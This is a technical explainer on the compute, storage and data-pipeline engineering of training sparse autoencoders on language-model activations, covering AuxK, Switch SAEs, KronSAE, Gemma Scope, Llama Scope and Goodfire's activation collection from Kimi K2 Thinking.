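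OpenAI set the number of selected latents to a power of two near d/2 and found that training was not very sensitive to it or to α. The error shrinks during training, so they normalised the auxiliary loss separately for each token. At large scale, the loss was very rarely NaN (not a number), which would have ruined the run, so the training code set it to zero in those cases.

AuxK adds only about 10 percent to the compute because it reuses the pre-activations from the encoder's forward pass and the rest of its work is sparse. With a million latents, its four sparse products over 512 latents add about 0.2 percent to the arithmetic, so most of the 10 percent probably comes from reading scattered rows of the weights and selecting a second set of latents. In a dense implementation, AuxK would add roughly three full-size products to a normal step, increasing the number by half.

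OpenAI combined AuxK with tied initialisation, in which each latent's encoder row starts out parallel to its decoder column, though the two can diverge during training. A latent that responds to a direction in the activation therefore initially adds the same direction to the reconstruction, so it can reduce the error from the start. If the encoder and decoder directions were random and unrelated, the latent's contribution would initially be noise.

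Gao and colleagues tested AuxK and tied initialisation on GPT-2 small, using SAEs with 2 million latents and k = 32. Without countermeasures, up to 90 percent of the latents were dead. With either measure or both, the number of dead latents rose sharply early on and then generally fell for the rest of training. The researchers attribute most of the improvement to using the two together. In a separate test with 131,072 latents, tied initialisation also substantially lowered the reconstruction error. Scaling the encoder so that the first reconstructions had the right length made no difference with tied initialisation and was slightly harmful without it.

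In the 16-million-latent SAE on GPT-4, 7 percent of the latents were dead, which leaves about 15.6 million live ones. Anthropic's widest SAE on Claude 3 Sonnet had twice as many latents but only about 11.7 million live ones, by the same 10-million-token criterion. Anthropic's April 2024 recipe also used tied initialisation, which alone was apparently not enough to prevent dead latents under an L1 penalty. The comparison is loose, because the language models, activation rules and probably the token budgets differed. The criterion is also lenient, because a latent counts as live if it activates even once in 10 million tokens, whether or not it represents a useful concept.

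Methods other than AuxK can also limit dead latents. OpenAI's ReLU baselines had about as few dead latents as its TopK SAEs, or fewer. On GPT-2 small, OpenAI gave dead latents new weights four times during training, and on GPT-4 it raised the L1 penalty gradually over the first 5 percent of the run. Gao and colleagues also noticed that the number of dead latents fell when they lowered the learning rate at the end of a run, but they didn't test this systematically.

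### Computing fewer pre-activations

Once the other matrix products are sparse, the main way to speed up a step with a large batch is to make the encoder faster. One option is to use fewer bits per number. In chanind-goodfire's tests, 8-bit matrix products hardly changed the reconstruction error, even on unusually large activations. But with a million latents, a step took 0.84 seconds with 8-bit products, compared with 0.80 seconds with 16-bit products.

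Switch SAEs, introduced in 2024, avoid computing most of the pre-activations. They divide the dictionary into E smaller SAEs, called experts, and a small router sends each token to one of them. The encoder's forward cost falls from 2nd to

$$2d\left(\frac{n}{E} + E\right)$$

where the second term is for the router. With 64 experts, an SAE with 16.8 million latents would compute 262,144 pre-activations per token, plus 64 router scores. The memory for pre-activations would also fall about 64-fold. The whole step would gain less, because the Adam update still covers every expert. In the example with a million latents and the larger batch, 64 experts would reduce the time from about 1.24 to 0.13 seconds, or ninefold.

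At equal compute with k = 32, Switch SAEs with 8 or 64 experts reconstruct activations better than ordinary TopK SAEs. When both are trained to convergence, Switch SAEs need more latents, and therefore more parameters, to reach the same error, although the gap narrows for larger SAEs. The extra parameters are a serious drawback for the largest dictionaries, whose weights and optimiser state already fill many GPUs.

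Duplication between experts can explain the gap. If tokens about a common concept go to several experts, each expert needs its own latent for that concept. *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) finds that the experts specialise little and share many redundant latents, and that Switch SAEs often perform about as well as ordinary TopK SAEs. Its alternative, Scale SAE, sends each token to at least two experts and selects the top k latents from their combined set. Using two experts doubles the encoder's compute compared with a Switch SAE of the same width.

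KronSAE keeps every latent available for every token but computes the pre-activations from shared parts. Kurochkin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders*, divide the latents into h groups called heads. Each head computes a "base" values u and b "extension" values v by ordinary dot products with the activation. Every pair of a base and an extension then forms one latent:

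$$z_{ij} = \begin{cases}\sqrt{u_i v_j} & \text{if } u_i > 0 \text{ and } v_j > 0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A head thus produces a × b latents from a + b dot products. The dictionary has n = hab latents, but the encoder computes only h(a + b) dot products. For 65,536 latents, some of the settings that Kurochkin and colleagues tried work out as follows:

| Bases a | Extensions b | Heads h | Dot products | Share of a normal encoder |
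|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 4,096 | 69,632 | 106% |
| 2 | 8 | 4,096 | 40,960 | 63% |
| 4 | 4 | 4,096 | 32,768 | 50% |
| 4 | 16 | 1,024 | 20,480 | 31% |
| 8 | 8 | 1,024 | 16,384 | 25% |

On Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-2B, two small open models, KronSAE cut the encoder's arithmetic by more than 40 percent while explained variance fell by less than 1 percent. In two of the three layers tested, results with one base per head were similar to TopK's, and the other settings caused small changes. But with one base per head, the encoder does slightly more arithmetic than a normal one, so any saving requires sharing that restricts what each latent can detect.

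The restriction may also make latents easier to interpret. KronSAE's latents scored higher on automated interpretability tests, and Kurochkin and colleagues treat the reduction in compute as a side benefit. But the individual bases and extensions were harder to interpret than the latents they formed. For example, one base responded to the suffix "-like", geographical regions and spiritual concepts, and the extension it was paired with determined which of these meanings the latent had.

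The method's performance also depends on the activation rule. With 32 active latents, explained variance was 0.814 for KronSAE with TopK and 0.809 for an ordinary TopK SAE. With JumpReLU, it fell from 0.813 to 0.790.

For very large SAEs, KronSAE would solve only part of the problem. The decoder keeps its full size, so the parameter count can fall by at most half. TopK still has to choose among all n latents, so a simple implementation would still create the full tokens-by-latents array. The widest dictionary tested had 65,536 latents, 1/256 as many as OpenAI's largest, and the main comparisons used only 250 million training tokens.

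### Fusing the encoder with TopK

A fused kernel combines the encoder product with the selection. It computes the pre-activations for one block of latents, updates a running list of the k largest for each token, and discards the block. Flash-SAE uses such an encoder and lists a 97 percent reduction in memory from never storing the dense latents. The gain in speed from fusion is probably smaller.

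The fused kernel still performs all 2·n·d operations and saves only the time spent writing and reading the array. For one shard of OpenAI's largest SAE, writing 8.6 GB and reading it back once would take about 5 milliseconds at an H100's memory bandwidth, while the encoder product takes 35 milliseconds. If the fused kernel's matrix product ran 15 percent slower than the standard one, fusing would save no time.

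*Sparton* (2026) reports this problem in text-retrieval models that score every word in a large vocabulary at every position of a text, then keep only each word's highest score. A fully fused Triton kernel used the least memory, but it multiplied matrices more slowly than the GPU vendors' tuned libraries. The final design computes the scores in blocks with a vendor library and reduces each block immediately with a Triton kernel. An SAE could process blocks of latents in the same way, although keeping the k largest values is harder than keeping one maximum. If it used AuxK, it would also need a second running list for the dead latents.

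## DeepMind's Gemma Scope and its 20 pebibytes of stored activations

Anthropic and OpenAI each put most of their effort into very wide SAEs at one place in one model, while Google DeepMind trained hundreds of narrower ones. Gemma Scope covers every layer of two open language models, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. Lieberum and colleagues wanted a comprehensive set because they considered it essential for circuit analysis, which traces how a model computes something over several layers.

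DeepMind trained SAEs at three sites in each layer of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B: the residual stream at the end of the layer, the output of the MLP, and the combined output of the attention heads, which carry information between tokens. The 2B model has 26 layers and the 9B model has 42, which makes 204 combinations of site and layer. Most of these have SAEs of two widths, and a few layers have SAEs of additional widths. DeepMind also trained SAEs on three layers of the larger Gemma 2 27B and some on a version of Gemma 2 9B trained to follow instructions.

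The release has more than 400 SAEs, counting each combination of model, site, layer and width once. DeepMind trained each combination at several levels of sparsity, about five on average, for a total of over 2,000 SAEs. With one SAE counted per combination, the release has more than 30 million latents, about as many as Anthropic's widest single SAE.

Many runs need the same activations, which is important for the data pipeline. A typical site in Gemma 2 9B had ten runs, one for each combination of two widths and five sparsity levels. The residual stream after layer 20, where DeepMind trained seven widths, had about 35.

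### Counting the bytes

DeepMind ran the language models once, wrote the activations to hard drives and trained all the SAEs from there. According to the Gemma Team's *Gemma 2* (2024), an activation in the residual stream of the 9B model has 3,584 entries. At 32 bits each, 8 billion of them take

$$8 \times 10^9 \times 3{,}584 \times 4 \text{ bytes} \approx 1.15 \times 10^{14} \text{ bytes}$$

This is 115 TB, or 104 tebibytes (TiB). A tebibyte is 2^40 bytes, about 10 percent more than a terabyte, and a pebibyte (PiB) is 1,024 tebibytes. Lieberum and colleagues report about 100 TiB per site and layer.

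The attention heads of the 9B model produce 4,096 numbers per token instead of 3,584, and those of the 2B model produce 2,048. With these sizes, the storage for all layers is as follows:

| Model | Numbers per token in one layer, all three sites | Layers | Storage for 8 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 6,656 | 26 | 4.9 PiB |
| Gemma 2 9B | 11,264 | 42 | 13.4 PiB |

The stored activations for a single token in the 9B model therefore take up 1.9 MB. The sum, 18.4 PiB, is slightly higher than the 17 PiB that Lieberum and colleagues report for the two models. They report about 20 PiB for the whole project. By the same arithmetic, the longer runs for the widest SAEs and the activations of the 27B model account for just under 1 PiB of the remainder. Much of the rest was extra tokens held in reserve.

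DeepMind could have halved all these figures by storing 16-bit numbers. Lieberum and colleagues tested lower precision only after training. Running the finished SAEs and the language model at 16 bits had a negligible effect on how well the SAEs reconstructed activations. This suggests but does not establish that 16-bit activations would also have been good enough for training.

### Storing compared with regenerating

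Lieberum and colleagues calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as generating them again. They expected this to hold in general, although the exact ratio depends on the language model and infrastructure.

They did not publish the calculation. A rough count of operations, which is not DeepMind's own, shows why regenerating is unattractive for narrow SAEs. With two operations per parameter for the language model and 12nd for the SAE, as before, the figures for Gemma 2 9B (9.24 billion parameters, d = 3,584) are:

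| Work | Operations per token |
|---|---|
| Running Gemma 2 9B | 18 billion |
| Training an SAE with 16,384 latents | 0.7 billion |
| Training an SAE with 131,072 latents | 5.6 billion |
| Training an SAE with 1,048,576 latents | 45 billion |

If every run regenerated its own activations, running the language model would take 26 times as many operations as training the narrowest SAE and about three times as many as training one with 131,072 latents. It would take fewer operations than the training only for SAEs with 524,288 latents or more. Stopping the language model at the layer under study would save about half of its operations on average.

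DeepMind trained about 1,260 SAEs on the 9B model at its two main widths. Regenerating the activations for every one of these runs would take about 1.4 × 10^23 operations in total, or 7 × 10^22 if the model always stopped at the layer each SAE was trained on. In their announcement of the release, Lieberum and colleagues said that all of Gemma Scope took about 15 percent of the compute used to train Gemma 2 9B. Google DeepMind trained that model on 8 trillion tokens, so by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, 15 percent of its training compute is 6.7 × 10^22 operations. Regenerating activations for every run would have at least doubled the project's compute.

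Training the SAEs probably took nearly all of the compute DeepMind used. At 12nd operations per token, training SAEs at all the published widths and token budgets, with five sparsity levels each, takes about 6 × 10^22 operations. Running the language models once over all the text takes roughly one percent of that.

This last figure weakens the case for storage, because one forward pass produces the activations for every site in the model. If DeepMind had trained all 1,260 SAEs together on the output of a single pass, the language model would have accounted for about 0.5 percent of the operations, and DeepMind would not have needed to store the activations for long. But with eight chips per SAE, this would have required about 10,000 synchronized chips, and changing a setting later would have required another pass.

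The hardware needed to store or regenerate the activations supports the same reading of the estimate. Running 8 billion tokens through the 9B model takes about 1.5 × 10^20 operations. Google Cloud's *TPU v3* lists a peak of 123 trillion operations per second for the chip DeepMind used for most of its SAEs, so one chip would need two weeks at peak speed or four weeks at half speed. The activations for one site fill six 20 TB hard drives, without spare copies. Ten days of storage would cost a tenth as much as regeneration if a day of chip time cost about 20 times as much as a day of one drive, which is plausible. For 100 days of storage to cost a tenth as much as regeneration, a day of chip time would have to cost about 200 times as much as a day of one drive.

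Storing activations from all 126 sites of the 9B model would take about 760 drives, but regenerating them takes the same single pass as regenerating one site. Storing them for ten days would then be ten times cheaper than regenerating them only if a day of chip time cost as much as 2,700 days of a drive. DeepMind's estimate therefore probably refers to regenerating activations for one or a few sites at a time, as a researcher would to retrain one SAE with a different sparsity setting.

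Lieberum and colleagues name three circumstances in which generating activations during training is the better choice:

- The available disk space has a hard limit.
- The disks cannot deliver the data fast enough.
- The exact combinations of settings are known in advance.

None of these conditions applied to DeepMind. Its researchers wanted to vary sparsity separately from the other settings and retrain SAEs whenever they liked, and they found that storing activations made this faster. The third condition also explains why the number of runs matters. A team that trains one SAE per site, with settings it already trusts, reads each activation once and gains little from keeping it.

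### Reading once for many runs

DeepMind processed a batch of 4,096 activations in 45 milliseconds when it trained an SAE with 131,072 latents on eight TPUv3 chips. For the residual stream of the 9B model, the data has to arrive at a rate of

$$\frac{4{,}096 \times 3{,}584 \times 4 \text{ bytes}}{0.045 \text{ s}} \approx 1.3 \times 10^9 \text{ bytes per second}$$

or about 1.2 GiB per second. This matches the statement of Lieberum and colleagues that a single SAE on Gemma 2 9B needs more than 1 GiB per second of disk reading.

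Five such runs at different sparsity levels would need 6 GiB per second if each read from disk separately. The narrowest SAEs, with 16,384 latents, do an eighth of the arithmetic per token, so at the same efficiency each could consume almost 10 GiB per second, and five could consume nearly 50. These figures are for one site in one layer.

DeepMind therefore placed servers between the disks and the training jobs, and all jobs for the same site and layer shared them. The system worked as follows:

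1. Several servers divided the stored activations for a site and layer among themselves. Each was responsible for one contiguous slice, so they could read from disk in parallel.
2. Each server kept a fixed number of batches in a buffer in memory.
3. The training jobs requested batches from the servers as they needed them, so several jobs could use a batch that a server had read from disk only once.
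4. While jobs requested batches, the server kept fetching new data, which replaced the oldest batches in its buffer.
5. Every job kept a record of the batches it had already processed.

The last step is necessary because jobs progress at different rates. Some crash, some temporarily lose their machines to other work on the cluster, and wider SAEs take longer per step than narrow ones. If a job falls behind, the servers may replace batches before it has seen them. The servers can then go through the dataset again to supply the missed batches, and the job's record prevents it from training on the same batch twice.

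Sharing reduces disk reads but leaves the traffic between servers and jobs unchanged, because every job receives its own copy of each batch. It also works best when the jobs run at similar speeds, because the servers have to read data separately for a job that falls too far behind the others.

Because the jobs are not synchronised, different SAEs may train on different data, and in a different order. A synchronised system could have given every job the same batches in the same order, but the slowest job would have held back all the others. Lieberum and colleagues found the gain in efficiency well worth the loss of control.

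The loss matters most for comparisons between SAEs. DeepMind trained a series of SAEs with 16,384 to 524,288 latents on one layer of each model so that researchers could study how latents split as a dictionary gets wider. Some differences between these SAEs may come from the order of the data rather than from width. The narrowest SAE also trained on half as many tokens as the others. Over one or two million steps, data order probably has a small effect compared with doubling the width, but DeepMind did not publish a test with two runs that differed only in data order.

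The servers may also have partly made up for DeepMind's limited shuffling. Lieberum and colleagues ran the language model on sequences of 1,024 tokens and shuffled the activations only within buckets of about a million. A bucket takes up 13 GiB for the 9B model, and DeepMind's files were 10 to 20 GiB, so each file probably held one bucket. A job that read the files one after another would have drawn hundreds of batches in a row from the same passages. If it took batches from several servers in turn, successive batches would have come from distant parts of the dataset. Lieberum and colleagues do not specify how jobs chose between servers.

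### Two ways of using eight chips

DeepMind trained most of its SAEs on groups of eight TPUv3 chips. It maximized data parallelism for the narrowest SAEs, which had 16,384 latents, and tensor sharding for all wider ones.

The reason for the exception is the connection between the chips and the host, the ordinary computer that feeds them. Under data parallelism, the host sends each chip only the tokens that chip will process. Under tensor sharding, every chip needs the entire batch. If the host sends each chip its own copy, eight chips receive eight times as much data in total. The table shows what this means for activations from the residual stream of the 9B model, assuming that a step with 16,384 latents takes an eighth of the measured 45 milliseconds:

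| | 16,384 latents | 131,072 latents |
|---|---|---|
| Time for one step | 5.6 ms | 45 ms |
| Data from the host under data parallelism | 59 MB | 59 MB |
| Rate needed | 10 GB per second | 1.3 GB per second |
| Data from the host under tensor sharding | 470 MB | 470 MB |
| Rate needed | 84 GB per second | 10 GB per second |

The host has to send the same amount of data regardless of the number of latents, but it has more time to send it when there are more latents. Tensor sharding with 131,072 latents needs about the same data rate as data parallelism with 16,384. With 16,384 latents, tensor sharding would need eight times that rate, and the chips would spend most of their time waiting for data.

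If the host connection were fast enough, tensor sharding would be better at both widths because the chips exchange less data. With tensor sharding, they sum a 59 MB array per batch. With data parallelism, the array is 470 MB for the narrower SAE and 3.8 GB for the wider one. These are 8 and 64 times as large, consistent with the ratio 2n/B that applied to OpenAI's run.

Tensor sharding also raises the arithmetic intensity of the matrix products, because each chip applies the weights it fetches to 4,096 tokens instead of 512. It speeds up the weight update too. Under data parallelism, each chip updates the entire SAE, which means moving about 19 GB for 131,072 latents. At the 900 GB per second that Google Cloud lists for the TPUv3, this takes 21 milliseconds, nearly half of a 45-millisecond step. Dividing the latents among eight chips reduces it to less than 3 milliseconds.

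Lieberum and colleagues' rule is to use the smallest degree of data parallelism at which the transfer from the host takes slightly less time than the training step. An engineer with eight chips could start with a single SAE spread over all of them. If the chips had to wait for data, the engineer could try two copies on four chips each, which would halve the number of tokens each chip receives, and then four copies on two chips each if they still had to wait.

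Most of the SAEs in Gemma Scope did not need to be split across chips to fit in memory. An SAE with 131,072 latents has 0.94 billion parameters. At 32 bits, the parameters, their gradients and Adam's second moment take about 11 GB, and a TPUv3 chip has 32 GiB. (DeepMind's optimiser settings make it unnecessary to store the first moment.) An SAE with a million latents takes 90 GB, so it has to be split across several of these chips. DeepMind trained some of its SAEs, especially the widest, on groups of four or sixteen TPUv5p chips, a later generation.

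### Half of peak speed

DeepMind reports a utilisation of 50.8 percent for the 45-millisecond step, meaning that the chips performed about half as many useful operations as their peak speed allows. An operation count gives a similar figure. At 12nd operations per token, a batch of 4,096 tokens takes 2.3 × 10^13 operations. Eight TPUv3 chips would need 23.5 milliseconds for this at peak speed, which is 52 percent of 45 milliseconds. Rounding of the step time and other details of the count could explain the small difference.

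The agreement indicates that DeepMind counted six dense matrix products per step and, unlike OpenAI, did not skip inactive latents. Sparse kernels would have helped less here than with OpenAI's dictionary, which was 128 times as wide.

The peak of 123 trillion operations per second applies only to 16-bit numbers, although DeepMind says all its experiments used 32-bit precision. To reach half of that peak, the chips probably rounded the inputs of each multiplication to 16 bits and accumulated the results in 32 bits, which is common on TPUs. If so, the matrix products did not use the full precision of the 20 PiB of stored activations.

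At 45 milliseconds per step, an SAE with 131,072 latents takes about a day to train on 8 billion tokens. Training the roughly 630 SAEs of this width on the 9B model one after another would have taken a single group of eight chips 21 months. The SAEs trained independently, so DeepMind could run as many at once as its available chips allowed.

### Small batches and three token budgets

DeepMind used batches of 4,096 tokens for every SAE and set the number of tokens by width:

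| Latents | Tokens | Steps | Where DeepMind trained them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 4 billion | 1.0 million | every site and layer of the 2B and 9B models |
| 32,768 to 524,288 | 8 billion | 2.0 million | one width at every site and layer of each model, the others at selected layers |
| 1,048,576 | 16 billion | 3.9 million | the residual stream at three layers of each model |

OpenAI took about 305,000 steps for 40 billion tokens, so a typical Gemma Scope run made more than six times as many weight updates on a fifth as many tokens. OpenAI needed large batches to spread one SAE over hundreds of accelerators. DeepMind instead had thousands of independent runs to distribute, each small enough for a few chips, and could already reach half of peak speed with batches of 4,096.

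The small batch also gave each latent enough examples at these widths. In the Gemma Scope SAEs with about 50 active latents per token, an average latent in a dictionary of 131,072 is active on 1.6 tokens per batch. The average for OpenAI's 16-million-latent SAE is about one if k is 128. With DeepMind's batch size and 50 active latents per token, a dictionary of a million latents would average only 0.2, so most latents would go several steps without an example.

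An earlier experiment supports the budget of 8 billion tokens. Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained JumpReLU, TopK and Gated SAEs with 131,072 latents on three layers of Gemma 2 9B, and judging by the training curves, all had converged by 8 billion tokens. No comparable result is available for the million-latent SAEs, which were trained on 16 billion. If the number of tokens needed for convergence grows with width n as n^0.65, as OpenAI found for GPT-4, an SAE eight times as wide needs about 3.9 times as many tokens. The 16 billion would then be enough only if the SAEs with 131,072 latents had converged after about 4 billion. By the same rule, the 4 billion tokens used for the narrowest SAEs were ample. OpenAI's exponent comes from a different model, activation function and batch size, so it only suggests that the widest Gemma Scope SAEs may have stopped training before they converged.

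When activations are stored, training on more tokens takes more disk space as well as more compute. Storing activations for 16 billion tokens at every site would have taken another 17 PiB, whereas the six sites where DeepMind trained million-latent SAEs added only about 0.5 PiB. Compute was a stronger reason than storage to train few of the widest SAEs, because training them at all 126 sites of the 9B model, at five sparsity levels, would have taken about as many operations as training Gemma 2 9B.

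DeepMind also had too many sites to tune each one separately. The typical size of activations varies between sites by several orders of magnitude, which changes the reconstruction error and therefore the effect of a given sparsity coefficient. DeepMind divided the activations at each site by a constant so that their mean squared length was 1. It could then use one learning rate for every run, and settings such as the sparsity coefficient transferred more reliably between sites. OpenAI, by contrast, had to lower the learning rate as its SAEs became wider.

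Using JumpReLU also simplified the system. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that it reconstructed activations as well as TopK or better at the same sparsity. Both left few dead latents, but only TopK needed OpenAI's auxiliary loss to do so. They regarded JumpReLU as a mild improvement overall, partly because it trains efficiently. One drawback is that the number of active latents can only be controlled indirectly, through the sparsity coefficient, but DeepMind wanted SAEs at several levels of sparsity anyway.

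DeepMind kept most of these choices for its next release. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) reports the same chip arrangement, sharding rule and shuffling method for single-layer SAEs, and the same batch size of 4,096 tokens, although the stored data had grown to about 110 petabytes.

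## Llama Scope and Kimi K2 Thinking: getting activations out of the model

DeepMind stored its activations because hundreds of runs would read them again, but few groups have 20 PiB of disk space. Llama Scope trained 256 SAEs on Llama-3.1-8B, with two widths at each of four positions in all 32 layers. Storing 8 billion activations from each of those 128 positions, at 16 bits per number, would take about 8.4 PB. Llama Scope instead generated activations during training and kept only a small buffer of them in memory.

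Goodfire, an interpretability company, saved about 33 TB of activations from a single layer of Kimi K2 Thinking. Its main difficulty was getting them out of the trillion-parameter model at a useful speed.

### A buffer that refills at half empty

In Llama Scope's method, the language model and the SAE take turns:

1. The language model processes text until it has filled a buffer with S activations, and the program shuffles them.
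2. The SAE trains on batches drawn at random from the buffer. Each activation leaves the buffer once the SAE has used it.
3. When the buffer is half empty, the language model processes new text and fills the free half.
4. The program shuffles old and new activations together, and training resumes.

A buffer of a million activations from Llama-3.1-8B takes 8.2 GB at 16 bits per number, however long the training run is. The buffered activations stay valid because the language model is frozen.

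Each cycle uses a random half of the buffer, so an activation remains in the buffer after j cycles with probability 2^−j and stays for two cycles on average. After the first few refills, half of every batch comes from the latest refill, a quarter from the one before it, an eighth from the one before that, and so on. A passage of 1,024 tokens supplies about 512 tokens in its first cycle and 256 in its second, and its last tokens leave the buffer after roughly ten cycles.

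This mixes passages better than emptying the buffer completely before each refill. Suppose the model refills the buffer when a fraction f is left, and each passage contributes m tokens. A token in a batch of B is then accompanied by an average of about

$$\frac{(m-1)\,B}{S}\,\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}(1-f)\,f^{\,2(i-1)} = \frac{(m-1)\,B}{S}\cdot\frac{1}{1+f}$$

other tokens from its own passage. Refilling an empty buffer (f = 0) gives the same result as DeepMind's separate buckets. Refilling at half empty reduces the number of companions by a third, as if the buffer were 1.5 times as large. Even refilling almost continuously could only halve it, and the program would have to reshuffle far more often, because each activation goes through 1/(1 − f) shuffles on average. At f = 0.5 that is two shuffles, and at f = 0.9 it is ten. Half empty is therefore a reasonable compromise, since it achieves two-thirds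 of the possible reduction with only two shuffles per activation.

The size of the buffer has a much larger effect. The table uses batches of 4,096 tokens, passages of 1,024 tokens, activations of 8 KB and the same illustrative correlation of r = 0.05 as the earlier calculations on shuffling:

| Activations in the buffer | Memory | Companions from the same passage | Effective batch |
|---|---|---|---|
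| no buffer | none | 1,023 | 79 |
| 16,384 | 0.13 GB | 170 | 430 |
| 100,000 | 0.8 GB | 28 | 1,700 |
| 1,000,000 | 8.2 GB | 2.8 | 3,600 |

The two middle sizes come from the documentation of current training libraries. Decode Research's *Extending SAELens*, a guide to a widely used open library, calls the same cycle a mixing buffer and uses 100,000 activations in its example. It recommends the buffer for any source that supplies activations in text order. The dictionary_learning library also refills its buffer when half the activations have been used, according to the copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software.

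The smallest buffer appears in the guide to Llama Scope's own code. The OpenMOSS research group, which includes He and colleagues, still maintains that code under a new name, as OpenMOSS's *Llamascopium* explains. The examples in the group's guide, *Train Sparse Autoencoders*, use a buffer of four batches, or 16,384 activations. These examples are for Pythia-160M, a small language model, and a user with a larger budget could enlarge the buffer using little extra memory.

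### Paying for the language model again

If activations aren't stored, the language model has to run again for every new SAE. For dictionaries as narrow as Llama Scope's, this takes more compute than training the SAEs. If each of the 256 SAEs had its own full forward pass, running the language model would take 4.1 trillion operations per training token, compared with 1.0 trillion for training all the SAEs with dense matrix products.

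SAEs that train at the same time can share one stream of activations. If all 256 did so, the language model would account for less than 2 percent of the operations. The SAEs' parameters, gradients and Adam moments would take about 2.7 TB, which would fill the memory of 35 H100s. A well-funded group could do this, but it would have to fix all the settings in advance, a restriction that DeepMind wanted to avoid.

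EleutherAI's sparsify library shares the stream this way. It can train SAEs for many layers in one run, but EleutherAI acknowledges that trying several settings on the same model takes longer than with stored activations. Users can't set the learning rate or the number of latents separately for each layer, so sharing the stream is more useful for training SAEs on every layer than for comparing training settings.

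OpenMOSS reports that training an SAE with 6,144 latents on 800 million tokens from Pythia-160M takes about six hours when the language model runs during training and about 30 minutes from stored activations, which take up 1.2 TB. If the difference is the time needed to generate the activations, ten runs would take about 60 hours without storage and about 10.5 hours with activations generated once and stored.

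The same timings suggest that the forward passes were inefficient. Six hours for 800 million tokens is 37,000 tokens per second, or about 12 trillion operations per second for a model of this size. That is roughly 1 percent of an H100's peak, though OpenMOSS may have used a slower GPU. OpenMOSS recommends running the language model in 16-bit precision because generating activations takes most of the training time.

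Reusing activations would also reduce the language model's computation. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov report in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* that an SAE's quality depends mainly on how many different activations it is trained on. Once there are enough, training repeatedly on the same stored set preserves reconstruction and interpretability. They tested this on Llama-3.1 and Qwen3 models with several activation rules, including TopK and JumpReLU. If an SAE used each activation four times, forward passes through Llama-3.1-8B would take 4 billion operations per training token instead of 16 billion.

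This finding conflicts with Bricken and colleagues' advice never to train on the same activation twice. That advice came from ReLU SAEs on a one-layer model, so each may be right in its own setting. If the newer result holds for very wide dictionaries, much smaller activation stores would suffice, and the choice between storing and regenerating activations would matter less.

### One set of devices or two

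When the language model and the SAE share a GPU, they also share its memory, and usually only one runs at a time. With a buffer of a million activations, each refill requires 500,000 tokens. At peak speed, an H100 takes 8 seconds to run Llama-3.1-8B on them and 0.8 seconds to train an SAE with 32,768 latents. The SAE would train for only one-eleventh of the time.

Putting the language model and the SAE on separate devices lets both run at once, but the engineer has to balance the two groups, or the faster one will sit idle some of the time. If all GPUs were equally efficient, this SAE would need ten GPUs running the language model for every GPU training the SAE. For an SAE with 131,072 latents, the ratio would be 2.5 to 1. The ratio shifts whenever the SAE's width or the language model changes.

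The open libraries mostly run the language model and the SAE on the same devices. The template in Decode Research's guide does this, although the trainer accepts any source of batches, so a user could write one that receives activations from other machines. EleutherAI's library copies every SAE to every GPU by default, which its documentation describes as simple but very memory inefficient. Another setting assigns the SAEs for different layers to different GPUs. The example for it trains an SAE on every second layer of Llama 3 8B and loads the language model at 8 bits per weight to save memory.

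Sparsify's documentation doesn't describe a mixing buffer. One of its example commands, run on eight GPUs, combines 64 sequences of 2,048 tokens into each update, or 131,072 tokens, the batch size OpenAI used. Without mixing, all the tokens of a sequence contribute to the same update, so at r = 0.05 the effective batch would be about 1,270 tokens. Large batches partly make up for the lack of shuffling, but they require many more operations per independent example.

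In OpenMOSS's guidelines for distributed training, one job generates activations on eight GPUs, each processing its own share of the text, and saves them to disk. A second job then trains the SAE on eight GPUs arranged as two copies of the dictionary, each split into four shards. Running the jobs separately makes it easier to arrange the GPUs to suit each one. OpenMOSS offers this disk-based method as well as the buffered one that Llama Scope used.

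Generating activations during training has one advantage for comparing SAEs. OpenMOSS's examples fix the shuffle's random seed, so two runs with the same text and settings should receive the same activations in the same order. DeepMind gave up this control by letting its jobs fetch batches independently.

### Collecting activations from Kimi K2 Thinking

Kimi K2 Thinking's trillion parameters take up 500 GB even at 4 bits each, and eight H100s have 640 GB of memory. This leaves little room for an SAE on the same GPUs, and running the language model again for every SAE would take a great deal of compute. Goodfire therefore ran the model once, saved the activations of one layer, and trained the SAE on them afterwards.

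Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* (25 February 2026) describes how the company added activation collection to SGLang, an open-source inference server. Goodfire also considered vLLM, another open-source server, but judged that SGLang would need fewer changes.

Inference servers handle text in two phases. In prefill, the server processes all the tokens of a prompt together, so a chip applies the weights it fetches to thousands of tokens and compute limits its speed. In decode, the server generates the response one token at a time, because each new token depends on the previous ones. The chip then applies the weights it fetches to only one token per request, so memory bandwidth limits its speed.

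Kimi K2 Thinking makes this difference larger because it is a mixture-of-experts model. Each token passes through only 8 of the 384 experts in a layer, so each expert processes one token in 48 on average. A batch therefore needs 48 times as many tokens to use the experts' weights as efficiently as those of an ordinary layer. Batches that large are easy to assemble in prefill but hard to assemble in decode.

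Training an SAE requires only the model's activations on a given text, without generating new text. Even if the text consists of the model's own responses, a program can generate them beforehand and submit them as prompts. Each activation depends only on its own token and those before it, so prefill yields the same activations the model had while generating the text, apart from small rounding differences. Goodfire could therefore ignore decode, and the time it reports for collecting activations excludes any time spent generating responses.

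Leaving out decode also simplified the code. Inference servers often record a fixed sequence of GPU operations, called a CUDA graph, and replay it to avoid the overhead of starting each operation separately. Code that saves activations only under certain conditions is difficult to insert into a recorded sequence. CUDA graphs mainly help decode, so Goodfire turned them off and lost little speed.

### Working out which token an activation belongs to

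An inference server rearranges its inputs to keep the GPUs busy. SGLang joins the tokens of unrelated requests into one long list, a technique called continuous batching. A mask prevents tokens from attending to those of other requests. SGLang also splits long prompts into chunks and processes them in separate forward passes, which limits the memory each pass needs.

Suppose the server processes at most 2,048 tokens per pass and receives prompt A with 3,000 tokens and prompt B with 500. The first pass contains the first 2,048 tokens of A. The second contains the remaining 952 tokens of A, followed by all of B. Counting from zero, row 100 of the second pass is token 2,148 of A and row 1,000 is token 48 of B, but a row's prompt and position cannot be determined from the activations alone.

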